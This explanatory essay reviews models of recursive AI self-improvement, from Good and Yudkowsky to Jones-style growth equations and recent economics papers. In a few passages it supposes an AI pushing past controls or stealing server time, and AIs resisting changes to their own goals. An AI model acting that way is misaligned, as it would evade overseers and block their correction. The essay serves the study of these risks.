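# Modelling returns on cognitive investment in recursive self-improvement

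## What are returns on cognitive investment?

Returns on cognitive investment are the additional problem-solving capacity that a person, a company or a machine gains by applying existing capacity to self-improvement. The term is used in the study of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help make still better ones. Developers already use AI to write code for new systems and to run experiments on them. Whether this feedback makes progress speed up, hold steady or fade depends on the returns, meaning how much further improvement each unit of added capacity produces. Computer scientists, philosophers and economists have modelled the process since the 1980s but still disagree widely about the size of the returns.

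### Good's argument and the word "unquestionably"

The classic statement comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

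The conclusion does not follow from the premises. They establish that a better machine is possible at each step, but not how much better it is or how much work it takes. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a counterexample in *The Singularity*, in which a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this series designs a better one, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and add that the feedback can stall when a necessary input, such as human labour or compute, runs short.

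In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recast Good's claim as a question about quantity. For him, the key issue is the return on "cognitive reinvestment", which means using the cognitive labour gained from more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms to produce larger, faster or better-designed minds. He deliberately left intelligence loosely defined because he thought a precise definition would already be part of an answer. Cognitive reinvestment includes an AI rewriting its own code, designing a successor or earning money to buy server time, as long as the system's usable problem-solving ability increases.

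### The Chicago pile

Yudkowsky illustrated returns with a simpler process, the nuclear chain reaction. On 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made self-sustaining chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, it releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms while others escape. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces through fission. The reaction grows if k is above one and dies out if k is below one.

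The pile reached k = 1.0006, a figure the Nuclear Museum also gives. Neutron intensity doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office of scientific information, the reactor was producing about half a watt.

The reaction grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons from uranium fission are "delayed", meaning they come from the later breakdown of fission products. The rest, the "prompt" neutrons, come from the fission itself. Counting prompt neutrons alone, the pile had k = 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only once the delayed neutrons arrived. If k had been 1.0006 from prompt neutrons alone, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. The fourteen doublings that took 28 minutes would then have taken 1.4 seconds, far too little time for anyone to push a control rod back in. So the size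 of the return determines whether the reaction grows, and the delay in the loop strongly affects how fast it grows.

Yudkowsky warned that "No argument by analogy is intended". Uranium atoms are not intelligent, and nothing about the pile is evidence for the value of k in AI. He also pointed out that Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, whereas nobody understands cognitive algorithms well enough to make that kind of forecast. He added that an AI with a goal may look for ways around an obstacle, while bricks do not push a control rod back out.

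Yudkowsky used the pile as an analogy to describe three cases. In one, the "intelligence fizzle", k is below one. The argument for this case is that most problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so w units of cognitive work return only about log(w). Using natural logarithms, an investment of 1,000 units returns 6.908. Adding that to the original 1,000 units and investing the total raises the return to 6.915, and another round adds less than 0.00001. In such a world, a machine as able as John von Neumann might still accomplish little, because earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries.

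"Intelligence combustion" corresponds to k slightly above one. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades by reinvesting what it produces, and on this view AI joins that economy gradually, with no single system mattering much compared with billions of people. The change could still be drastic. Yudkowsky associated the view with the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

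The "intelligence explosion" requires a prompt k well above one. An AI reinvests its gains almost at once, in its own algorithms or in existing hardware, without waiting for new chip factories. Humans have never been able to do this with their own brains, which is the main reason Yudkowsky gives for thinking that past economic growth may be a poor guide. He treats the three cases as points on a spectrum that combines several separate quantities into one. He asks about an agent improving itself as fast as it can, setting aside regulation and the AI's own preferences.

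### Chalmers's thesis and Bostrom's ratio

Chalmers approached the same gap in Good's reasoning by restating the argument as a series of logical steps. In his version, there will be human-level AI, then AI more intelligent than any human, then AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The last step depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation were 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence would be more than 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. The thesis could fail because intelligence has a ceiling, because returns diminish, or because more intelligent systems are not better designers.

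Whether returns diminish also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers conceded that for any measure on which his argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds, there is almost certainly another, perhaps the logarithm of the first, on which it fails. If intelligence grows by 10% at each step on the first measure, its logarithm grows by a fixed amount, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. He responded by admitting only measures that agree well enough with people's intuitive sense of intelligence. To meet a separate objection, that no single thing deserves the name "intelligence", he restated the argument for a specific capacity, such as programming ability, that can be used to increase itself and whose growth also improves the abilities people care about.

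Whether design ability keeps pace with intelligence is an empirical question, and Chalmers offers little support for the claim that it does. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) points out that Chalmers's only evidence is a comparison between Turing and an average person. That comparison comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and it conflates intelligence with skill at design. Thorstad is right that it cannot justify a claim about dozens of generations of AI systems.

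Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, put the relation into an equation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort spent improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. These terms make the equation true by definition, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* notes, so its predictions depend on how the two terms change. Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise after AI reaches human level, first because success attracts money and people, and then more steeply past a "crossover" at which the AI itself does most of the improving. Ordinary tools are far from that point. In the guide's example, making Google's search engine 10% better speeds up the company's own work by only about 0.05%, because its staff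 spend about 0.5% of their hours searching.

Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance, and *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) showed that this gap is serious. If optimisation power rises in line with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in line with intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth approaches linear. Benthall went too far in saying that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance, since the guide's summary of the chapter lists diminishing returns for diet, drugs and, eventually, brain emulation. For AI, though, Bostrom thought that recalcitrance might well be low, partly because a system could read everything people have already written and a project could buy more hardware. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible early on but finds no reason in them to expect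 recalcitrance to stay low for long.

### Quantities with units

Later models mostly replace intelligence with measurable quantities. The central one is algorithmic efficiency, A, which measures how little computing power, or compute, developers need to reach a given level of AI performance. Halving the compute needed doubles A. Cunningham and colleagues track the compute needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text. Algorithmic progress cut that by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

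Capability, written C, is what a system can do at all. A cheaper system with the same abilities raises efficiency but not capability, although developers can spend the savings on training a more capable one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that models built on A alone describe an "efficiency explosion", which is perhaps a lower bound on what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making systems more intelligent.

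Gains in A are software progress, meaning better methods on the same chips. Hardware progress means better chips or more of them, and it has to wait for factories, electricity and money. Developers use the chips they have to train models (training compute), test research ideas (experimental compute) and run finished models (inference compute). When finished models do AI research, economists write the inference compute used to run them as K.

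An elasticity relates such quantities by giving the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. With a constant elasticity of one, doubling the input doubles the output; with 0.5, doubling the input raises the output by only 41%. An elasticity stays the same whether chips are counted in thousands or in millions, but it changes if a quantity is measured on a logarithmic scale, so Chalmers's problem with scales applies to any model that includes capability.

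### Linear, exponential and faster

If A improves at a speed proportional to A^p, then p is also an elasticity. When A is one percent higher, improvement is about p percent faster. The table uses the equation dA/dt = 0.1 × A^p, starting from A = 1, with time in years.

| Years | Linear (p = 0) | Exponential (p = 1) | Faster than exponential (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
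| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | no finite value |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, and exponential growth adds the same percentage. When p is above one, the percentage itself keeps rising, and in this equation A passes every finite level before a fixed date, here year ten. This is called singular growth. Halfway to that date, the three columns are still close together and could easily be indistinguishable in noisy data. Thorstad uses a more dramatic example from Bostrom's book, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. If intelligence instead grew exponentially, doubling every two years, the same thousandfold gain would take about twenty years. Ord uses equations of a different form to show that growth can also outpace every exponential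 without ever becoming infinite.

Growth in this equation is faster than exponential only when p exceeds one. The threshold of one in the Chicago pile is different, because the reaction there grows exponentially when k stays slightly above one.

### Four terms that writers often confuse

"Recursive self-improvement" has had several meanings. Cunningham and colleagues note that some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology since the dawn of humanity, while others reserve it for technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Ord applies it to AI, and includes cases where humans still do nearly all the work or where the gains soon fade. His broad usage has the advantage of not assuming a particular outcome.

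Full automation of AI research concerns who does the work, and it doesn't guarantee fast progress. Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" as the point at which AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ people at that point, because of regulation or slow adoption. Even if AI did all the research, each gain could be half the size of the last, as in Chalmers's series.

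Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases where AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Acceleration here means a rising percentage rate of growth, so steady exponential progress does not qualify, even though its yearly gains keep getting larger. Nor does progress that speeds up only because a company keeps buying more chips. People may still do part of the research, provided that their number does not have to grow. If better software alone drives the acceleration, it is a software intelligence explosion.

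Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" without the qualifier to mean something much stronger, that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Good meant only that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, and Chalmers did not require infinity either. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, since some limit will make the equations fail before the critical date. AI could therefore do everything Good predicted without meeting Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 definition.

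## Which questions can be studied without alignment or geopolitics?

The outcome of recursive self-improvement depends on more than returns on cognitive investment. A government could forbid companies to let AI systems design their successors, or a company could stop voluntarily. An AI system could also pursue aims its developers never intended, which is a failure of alignment. Most formal work on recursive self-improvement deliberately leaves these possibilities out, an approach Yudkowsky argued for in 2013.

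### The restricted question

Yudkowsky proposed asking what return on cognitive reinvestment a rational agency could achieve if it tried to improve itself as fast as possible and faced no obstacles beyond those that exist today. By "agency" he meant either a single system or a well-coordinated group, so the question covers both one AI rewriting its own code and a large population of AIs working together. "Rational" has roughly its economic meaning, which is that the agency buys resources where they are cheap and invests where it expects the highest return.

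He kept ordinary obstacles in the analysis, such as the firewalls people use to protect their home computers. He excluded obstacles that someone would first have to create, such as a worldwide organisation that hunts down self-improving AIs, like the Turing Police in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. He also set aside events that would halt AI research for unrelated reasons, such as global warming wrecking the world economy, and AIs that prefer to improve slowly. He thought sufficiently skilled designers could build such an AI, but he expected it to be hard to write that restraint into its preferences.

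He hoped that people could then work on the question without being experts in alignment or international politics.

### Why leave so much out?

One reason to set alignment and geopolitics aside is that the debate otherwise goes in a circle. A sceptic can say that it hardly matters whether an intelligence explosion is possible, because regulators would prevent one, and then say that it hardly matters whether regulators could, because an explosion is impossible. Neither claim gets examined, and both could be false. Sceptics don't have to argue this way. Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions behind the idea of an intelligence explosion would be just as strong or weak if no government regulated AI.

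The other reason is that deciding whether to slow AI down requires an estimate of how fast it would improve otherwise. Slowing it down has drawbacks, which are justified only if it would otherwise improve quickly. Yudkowsky argued that if the maximum rate of improvement is already low, there is little point in designing an AI that refuses to improve faster than its programmers can check. Policymakers also need this estimate to judge how much time they would have. He singled out the steepness of the curve near human-level ability, because a steep curve there would leave the world little chance to react, and the smoothness of early growth, because smooth growth would make a slowly improving system less worrying.

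A model that includes no deliberate slowdown can still help show where one would work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as the research output per unit of inference compute on those tasks. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, with a return above one for each. Tadepalli puts the return at 3.45 for capability and only 1.07 for efficiency. Lowering the efficiency return by about 6% would therefore rule out an explosion in the model, while a modest slowdown in capability would not change the outcome.

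The 6% figure is not a usable target, because the 95% range for the efficiency return runs from 0.45 to 2.52. At the top of that range a government would have to cut the return by 60%, and over much of the lower part it would have to do nothing. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is firmer, because it held in 80% of the simulations Tadepalli ran with different values for the uncertain inputs.

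### What later authors hold fixed

Ord begins with reasons to fear recursive self-improvement, including the possibility that a single unaligned AI could corrupt every system built after it. He also lists possible restrictions, from close monitoring to a cap on how much capability can increase each month. He then sets these risks and responses aside, though he clearly considers them important, and studies the mathematics of growth.

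The economists do the same by stating which quantities they hold fixed. Tadepalli fixes the number of human researchers and the stock of compute, arguing that new compute is unlikely to be part of the feedback over the short periods in which people fear an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues fix every outside input because their definition of self-sustaining acceleration requires it.

The resulting questions are narrower than Yudkowsky's 2013 question. His AI could buy or steal time on other people's servers, which an AI with a fixed stock of compute cannot do. Even if a model showed that software alone cannot sustain an acceleration, his AI might still sustain one with extra hardware.

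Models also differ in what they include in the self-improvement loop. Cunningham and colleagues' fullest model includes compute, because income from better AI pays for more chips. Tadepalli includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, so that model cannot show whether a shortage of experimental compute would stop an explosion. If two papers hold different things fixed, they can reach opposite conclusions about self-sustaining acceleration without contradicting each other.

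### Sorting the questions

The table sorts eight questions by whether the returns and the technical limits alone are enough to answer them. Generation time is how long one full cycle of the feedback loop takes.

| Question | Separable? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Does growth accelerate with outside inputs fixed? | Yes | How strongly better AI speeds up the next improvement |
| What is the maximum pace? | Yes | The gain from each cycle and the shortest possible generation time |
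| Which input holds progress back? | Yes | How easily AI labour, human labour and compute replace one another |
| Where does growth level off? | Yes | Limits of algorithms, chips, training data and physical resources |
| Does one project pull far ahead? | Partly | The returns, and also how fast ideas spread between rivals |
| In which year does it happen? | No | The returns, and also investment, regulation and the starting point |
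| Who benefits? | No | Who controls the systems, and what the systems aim at |
| Is the result good? | No | The systems' aims, and what people do with them |

A "yes" means the question has a conditional answer. For instance, if Ord is right that generation times cannot shrink to zero, that minimum limits the pace whether or not any government approves of the research. A government might stop the process well below the limit, but that would not change the limit.

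Whether one project pulls ahead depends partly on the returns, because fast growth magnifies a small lead. Suppose two projects follow the same exponential path, one seven days behind the other. If their systems double in ability every six months, the leader is less than 3% ahead. If they double every day, it is ahead by a factor of 128. Yudkowsky imagined an extreme case, in which a trick produces superintelligence within five seconds of its discovery. A rival is unlikely to find the same trick in those five seconds, so the returns alone would determine whether one project pulled ahead.

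With slower growth, it matters a great deal whether improvements spread between projects. Yudkowsky compared China, whose economy was growing by about 8% a year when he wrote, with Australia, whose economy was growing by about 3%. China was growing faster because it could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. Early humans, by contrast, kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. AI projects could resemble either case. If they publish their methods or sell them to one another, laggards can catch up. If they keep their methods secret, or build systems so different that an improvement to one is useless in another, the leader's advantage compounds. The outcome depends partly on technical facts and partly on decisions about secrecy, and Yudkowsky allowed that it might be close enough for policy to change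 it.

Calendar dates are harder still to predict. In the previous section's example of faster-than-exponential growth, A passed every finite level by year ten. If a developer withdrew resources and every improvement took twice as long, A would do so by year twenty instead, but the curve would have the same shape. Researchers can therefore work out the shape without knowing the developer's budget, but they would need to know it to predict the year.

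Forecasters also disagree about the technical facts. Yudkowsky reported that his median date for an intelligence explosion was 45 years earlier than that of another researcher, Carl Shulman, and concluded, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". He also noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated in the 1980s how powerful a computer would have to be to match the human brain. Engineers built such computers by 2008, several years sooner than Moravec predicted, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Forecasts still change, even though forecasters now have far more evidence. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved a median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. The date was for AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

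We can infer even less from the returns about who gains. An algorithm that improves one AI can be copied to another, but nobody can install it in a human brain. Yudkowsky therefore thought that people could be left behind even if many AI projects advanced together and traded freely, unless some of the AIs had the specific goal of helping them. High returns increase both the possible benefit and the possible harm from a powerful AI, and in his view which of these results depends strictly on the AI's goals.

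AI could be dangerous even if returns are low. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. This one-time speedup would bring many of the same dangers as a self-sustaining acceleration.

### Does "as fast as possible" assume a motive?

Saying that an agency improves itself as fast as it can seems to assume a preference, since the agency or someone else must want this. The restricted question was supposed to leave preferences out. Newer models keep this assumption as a rule about how developers use their resources. Tadepalli, for example, assumes that an AI developer divides researchers and compute among tasks to produce the most research. A company that reserved some of these resources for safety work would progress more slowly than the model implies.

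Yudkowsky's answer relied on AI motives. He argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to become more capable, whether it wants to build a flourishing civilisation or fill space with giant cheesecakes. That may be true, but anyone who relies on it is again making a claim about what AIs would want.

The phrase is better read as an upper limit. An engineer can work out a car's top speed without knowing whether the driver is in a hurry, and a modeller can ask how fast an AI could improve without predicting that it will try. The limit is most useful when it is low, because then no motive could produce an explosion. If it is high, the actual speed could be anywhere from zero up to the limit, so motives matter.

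### Is checking part of the research?

Testing a research idea can take longer than having it. Suppose a project takes ten days, eight for the work and two for people to check the result. An AI that does the work a hundred times faster cuts the total to just over two days, so the whole project speeds up less than fivefold. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making a finished model run on less compute, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture. A model of recursive self-improvement that leaves out checking will overstate the returns.

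The restricted question can easily include checks of this sort. Even an agency with no interest in safety has to find out whether its changes are improvements, so a modeller can count the checking as part of the work.

Checking that a new system still has the right goals is harder to separate from alignment. Yudkowsky expected careful projects to demand something close to a proof before they let an AI modify itself, and he thought the delay would seriously handicap them against less careful rivals. He also argued that most AIs with goals would avoid any change to their own code that altered those goals, because a successor with different goals would no longer pursue the original ones. Such an AI would do some of the same checking for its own reasons, so the delay isn't only a matter of safety policy. How long the checking took would depend on how hard goals are to preserve, which is an alignment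 problem. A model that leaves out this delay still gives an upper limit on speed, but the true maximum for such an AI could be a good deal lower.

### Which year is "today"?

The restricted question counts only obstacles that already exist, so its answer, taken literally, depends on the year in which it is asked. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Someone who asks the question now should presumably count such opposition, although it did not exist in 2013.

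Newer models largely avoid the problem by stating which inputs are fixed and leaving out the date. Whether progress accelerates with a given amount of compute and number of researchers doesn't depend on the year. If data centres are cancelled, a modeller can enter a smaller figure for compute. Changing an input works less well when an obstacle changes how research is done. For example, a law requiring a person to approve each new experiment would make human labour essential at a step where AI might otherwise replace it, so the modeller would need a different equation.

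### From the restricted question to a forecast

Chalmers concludes that superintelligent AI will arrive "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it, such as a natural disaster or a lack of motivation to build the machines. In his reply, the philosopher Prinz (2013) objected more broadly that the likelihood of superintelligence therefore depends on the likelihood of defeaters, so one cannot show that superintelligence is likely while setting them aside.

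He is right about the forecast, and Yudkowsky did not claim otherwise. Yudkowsky wrote that predicting real outcomes might or might not require adding back some of the omitted issues. Cunningham and colleagues add some back after their calculations, warning that political and social barriers could stop a technically possible acceleration.

Answering the restricted question gives one part of such a forecast. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that returns are high enough for an explosion, and a 40% chance that, if they are, nothing else prevents it. The chance of an explosion is then 20%. The 40% has to be estimated for a world in which returns are high, and people in that world might behave differently. Governments that saw AI improving so quickly might be more willing to intervene, and companies might be more eager to race.

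## How does the standard growth model link research effort to AI progress?

Economists were studying the returns on research long before AI systems could do any of it, because they wanted to explain why incomes keep rising. Part of the answer is that once someone has written a spreadsheet program or bred a better kind of rice, any number of people can use the idea at once. Most recent models of recursive self-improvement take an equation from this literature and change one term.

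### Jones's equation

In the early 1990s, many growth models predicted that an economy with more researchers would grow faster for good. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted this prediction, and proposed a modified model. Its central equation is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the stock of ideas that makes a whole economy productive. In the AI versions, it is usually algorithmic efficiency. The left side of the equation is the speed at which A rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant representing how productive each researcher is.

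The duplication parameter, λ, is the elasticity of progress to research effort at a given time. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 52% faster, because some of them try the same ideas and a bigger project needs more coordination. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

Idea difficulty, β, is easier to understand after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage rate of growth:

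growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by 29%. Their yearly gains still increase in absolute terms, because better technology also helps them work, but more slowly than A. If β is above one, even the absolute gains shrink. Economists call this rising difficulty "fishing out". Tadepalli gives two examples from AI: removing duplicate text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Both were large, fairly easy gains that developers can make only once.

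*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) illustrates β with computer chips. From 1971 to 2010, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, while research effort rose 18-fold. If β had been zero, the transistor count's growth rate would have risen in line with research effort. Instead it stayed steady, so by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. That implies a β of about 0.2 for chips. For the US economy as a whole, Jones puts β at about 3 if λ is one, which means that ideas get harder to find much faster as technology advances than they do for chips.

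### What a fixed staff can achieve

If L never changes, A keeps rising, but each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last. Suppose β = 0.5 and the first doubling takes four months. The second then takes 5.7 months, the third takes eight, and the tenth takes more than seven years. The ten doublings raise A a thousandfold and take 25 years in total.

To keep doubling efficiency every four months with λ = 0.6, the developer would need 78% more researchers for each doubling, or almost six times as many every year. The required hiring depends on r, the returns to research effort, which equals λ divided by β, here 1.2. Each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles efficiency r times. When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows r times as fast.

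An economy that depends on human researchers therefore needs ever more of them, and Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on population growth. By his later accounting, though, population growth explains only about 20% of American growth since 1950. Most of the rest came from better education, less misallocation of resources and a rising share of people in research worldwide, none of which can continue indefinitely.

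Jones explains that better researchers can't substitute for more researchers in the long run. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, twenty years produce a much better researcher, but the next generation gets the same benefit from the same twenty years. For quality to grow exponentially, a child whose parents knew twice as much would have to learn twice as much per hour at school, and Jones finds essentially no evidence of this. AI might be different because machines could replace people in producing ideas, which Jones names as one way growth could speed up.

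### When AI does the research

Suppose AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then the inference compute available to run AI researchers, K, multiplied by how efficiently they use it:

L = K × A

If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the research enlarges the workforce without developers having to hire anyone.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how large this workforce could be in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about ten trillion tokens, or short chunks of text, a day. In tests of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a tenfold margin of error either way. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.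 The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost about as much to run as today's systems, which may not be true of the first ones.

Substituting K × A for L in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × K^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

A higher A now supplies more researchers, which adds λ to the exponent, but it also leaves fewer easy ideas, which subtracts β. The growth rate is therefore proportional to A^(λ−β). With K fixed, it rises over time exactly when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is above one. If r equals one, growth is exponential. If r is below one, growth slows, though more gently than with a fixed human staff.

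The exponent 1+λ−β is p in the earlier table on linear, exponential and singular growth, so any r above one produces singular growth in this model. Ord points out that Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec from 1999 made the same substitution before it was used for AI software, in equations for AI researchers who speed up the improvement of computer chips.

In 2025, the research organisation Forethought argued that once AI could fully automate AI research, software progress could plausibly keep getting faster even if hardware stayed constant. The condition on r allows for this despite diminishing returns. Even if β is well above zero, so that every improvement is harder than the last, progress will still accelerate if the workforce grows fast enough to compensate.

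### Which kind of efficiency?

Whether the step from A to L is valid depends on what A measures. It is clearly valid if A measures inference efficiency, because halving the compute needed to run an AI researcher lets a company run twice as many. But most data on algorithmic progress concern the compute needed to train a model, and reducing that doesn't by itself reduce the compute needed to run the finished model.

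Chan and colleagues treat the two cases separately. When training becomes more efficient, a developer with the same chips can train a more capable model, so it gets better researchers instead of more of them. The equation still works if doubling training efficiency is worth the same as doubling the number of researchers. They call this assumption "potentially questionable" and note that nobody knows whether research effort brings similar returns in training and inference efficiency. An r estimated from data on training efficiency may therefore be wrong for a workforce that grows through more efficient inference.

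### Same r, different speed

The table applies the model to a developer whose first doubling of efficiency takes four months. It gives the total months needed for 5, 10 and 20 doublings (improvements of 32-fold, about a thousandfold and about a millionfold). The last column shows when A passes every finite level.

| Researchers | λ | β | r | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Divergence |
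|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human staff | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 45 | 299 | 9,879 | never |
| AI | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 17 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| AI | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 19 | 34 | 59 | 117 |
| AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 20 | 40 | 80 | never |
| AI | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 23 | 56 | 167 | never |

The top two rows have the same λ, β and starting speed. They differ only in that the number of AI researchers, unlike the number of human researchers, grows as efficiency rises. This cuts the time for a thousandfold improvement from 25 years to 2.5.

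With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. The first takes 4 months, the second 3.73 and the third 3.48, and the infinite series adds up to 60 months. Halving both parameters leaves r at 1.2, but each doubling then takes about 3% less time than the one before, and the total rises to 117 months. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before, so progress slows even though AI does all the work.

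The change in speed depends on λ − β, which equals β × (r − 1). Progress speeds up if r is above one and slows down if r is below one, but the size of the change also depends on β. So two researchers who agree that r is 1.2, and agree on the length of the first doubling, could still disagree by almost five years about when the model diverges.

Acceleration in these examples is also slower than the word "explosion" suggests. In the second row, progress is only twice as fast after a thousandfold improvement in efficiency, and ten times as fast after a ten-billionfold improvement. Software might well reach its limits before then, in which case the model's divergence date would have little bearing on what happens.

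### The jump when AI labour arrives

The examples so far take the initial speed of progress as given, but AI researchers would also raise that speed by enlarging the workforce. If AI multiplied research labour by 1,000, progress would become about 63 times faster with λ = 0.6 and about eight times faster with λ = 0.3. This one-off jump depends on λ and the size of the new workforce, and it happens whether r is above or below one.

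A jump in the pace of progress can matter a great deal even when no acceleration follows. Suppose that r is 0.8, as in the last row of the table, and that AI labour makes progress ten times faster at the start. The first doubling then takes 12 days instead of four months. Each later doubling takes longer, but the pace does not fall back to its old level until efficiency has risen ten-billion-fold, which takes about 50 months. If progress had stayed at the old pace, the same improvement would have taken 11 years.

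For the same reason, a company that finds its research going ten times faster can't infer r from that jump alone. To estimate r, it would need to know how the speed changes afterwards, with compute and staff unchanged.

The jump is also unlikely to come all at once. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% within about half a year, by August 2026. As Ord notes, a model can include both human and AI labour and let the AI share rise over time. The jump then becomes a gradual rise, during which growth speeds up because AI is taking over more of the work. This too can look like self-sustaining acceleration from outside, but it ends when there is no more work to take over, unless r is above one.

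### Putting probabilities on the outcome

Davidson and Houlden (2025) combined the jump and the later feedback in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They assumed that AI could do all AI research and that compute stayed fixed. They ran a simulation many times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random each time. The initial speed-up ranged from 2-fold to 32-fold, and r from 0.4 to 3.6. Software could improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of AI progress before reaching its limits. They also assumed that returns worsen as software nears those limits, which keeps the simulated growth finite.

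They estimated about a 60% chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, when compute was also growing quickly, so software would have to match that pace without that growth.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges. The draws were log-uniform, so every doubling within a range was equally likely, and about 58% of draws of r from 0.4 to 3.6 are above one. This is close to the 60% result, but that result also depends on the size of the initial jump. A run with r below one can make three years of progress in one if it begins with a 30-fold jump, and a run with r slightly above one can fail to do so if the jump is only twofold. Someone who thought the first AI researchers would bring at most a fourfold speed-up should expect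 a much less dramatic outcome, even with the same view of r.

The range for the limits has the weakest support. It rests partly on interviews in which people guessed how much more efficient than the human brain an AI could become. Davidson has called these estimates especially speculative, and has agreed that it is fair to object that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation allows. A wider range would make very large explosions more likely, and early fizzles too if it extended downwards as well as upwards.

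### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half after full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research, which makes r about 1.4. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress takes to double training efficiency. Progress is ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, and the first nine doublings take 17 months in total.

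The calculation is simple enough to check by hand. The authors acknowledge that it ignores shortages of compute and data and assumes that r stays constant. For two of the three fields, the uncertainty range includes values of r below one, at which progress would slow down instead.

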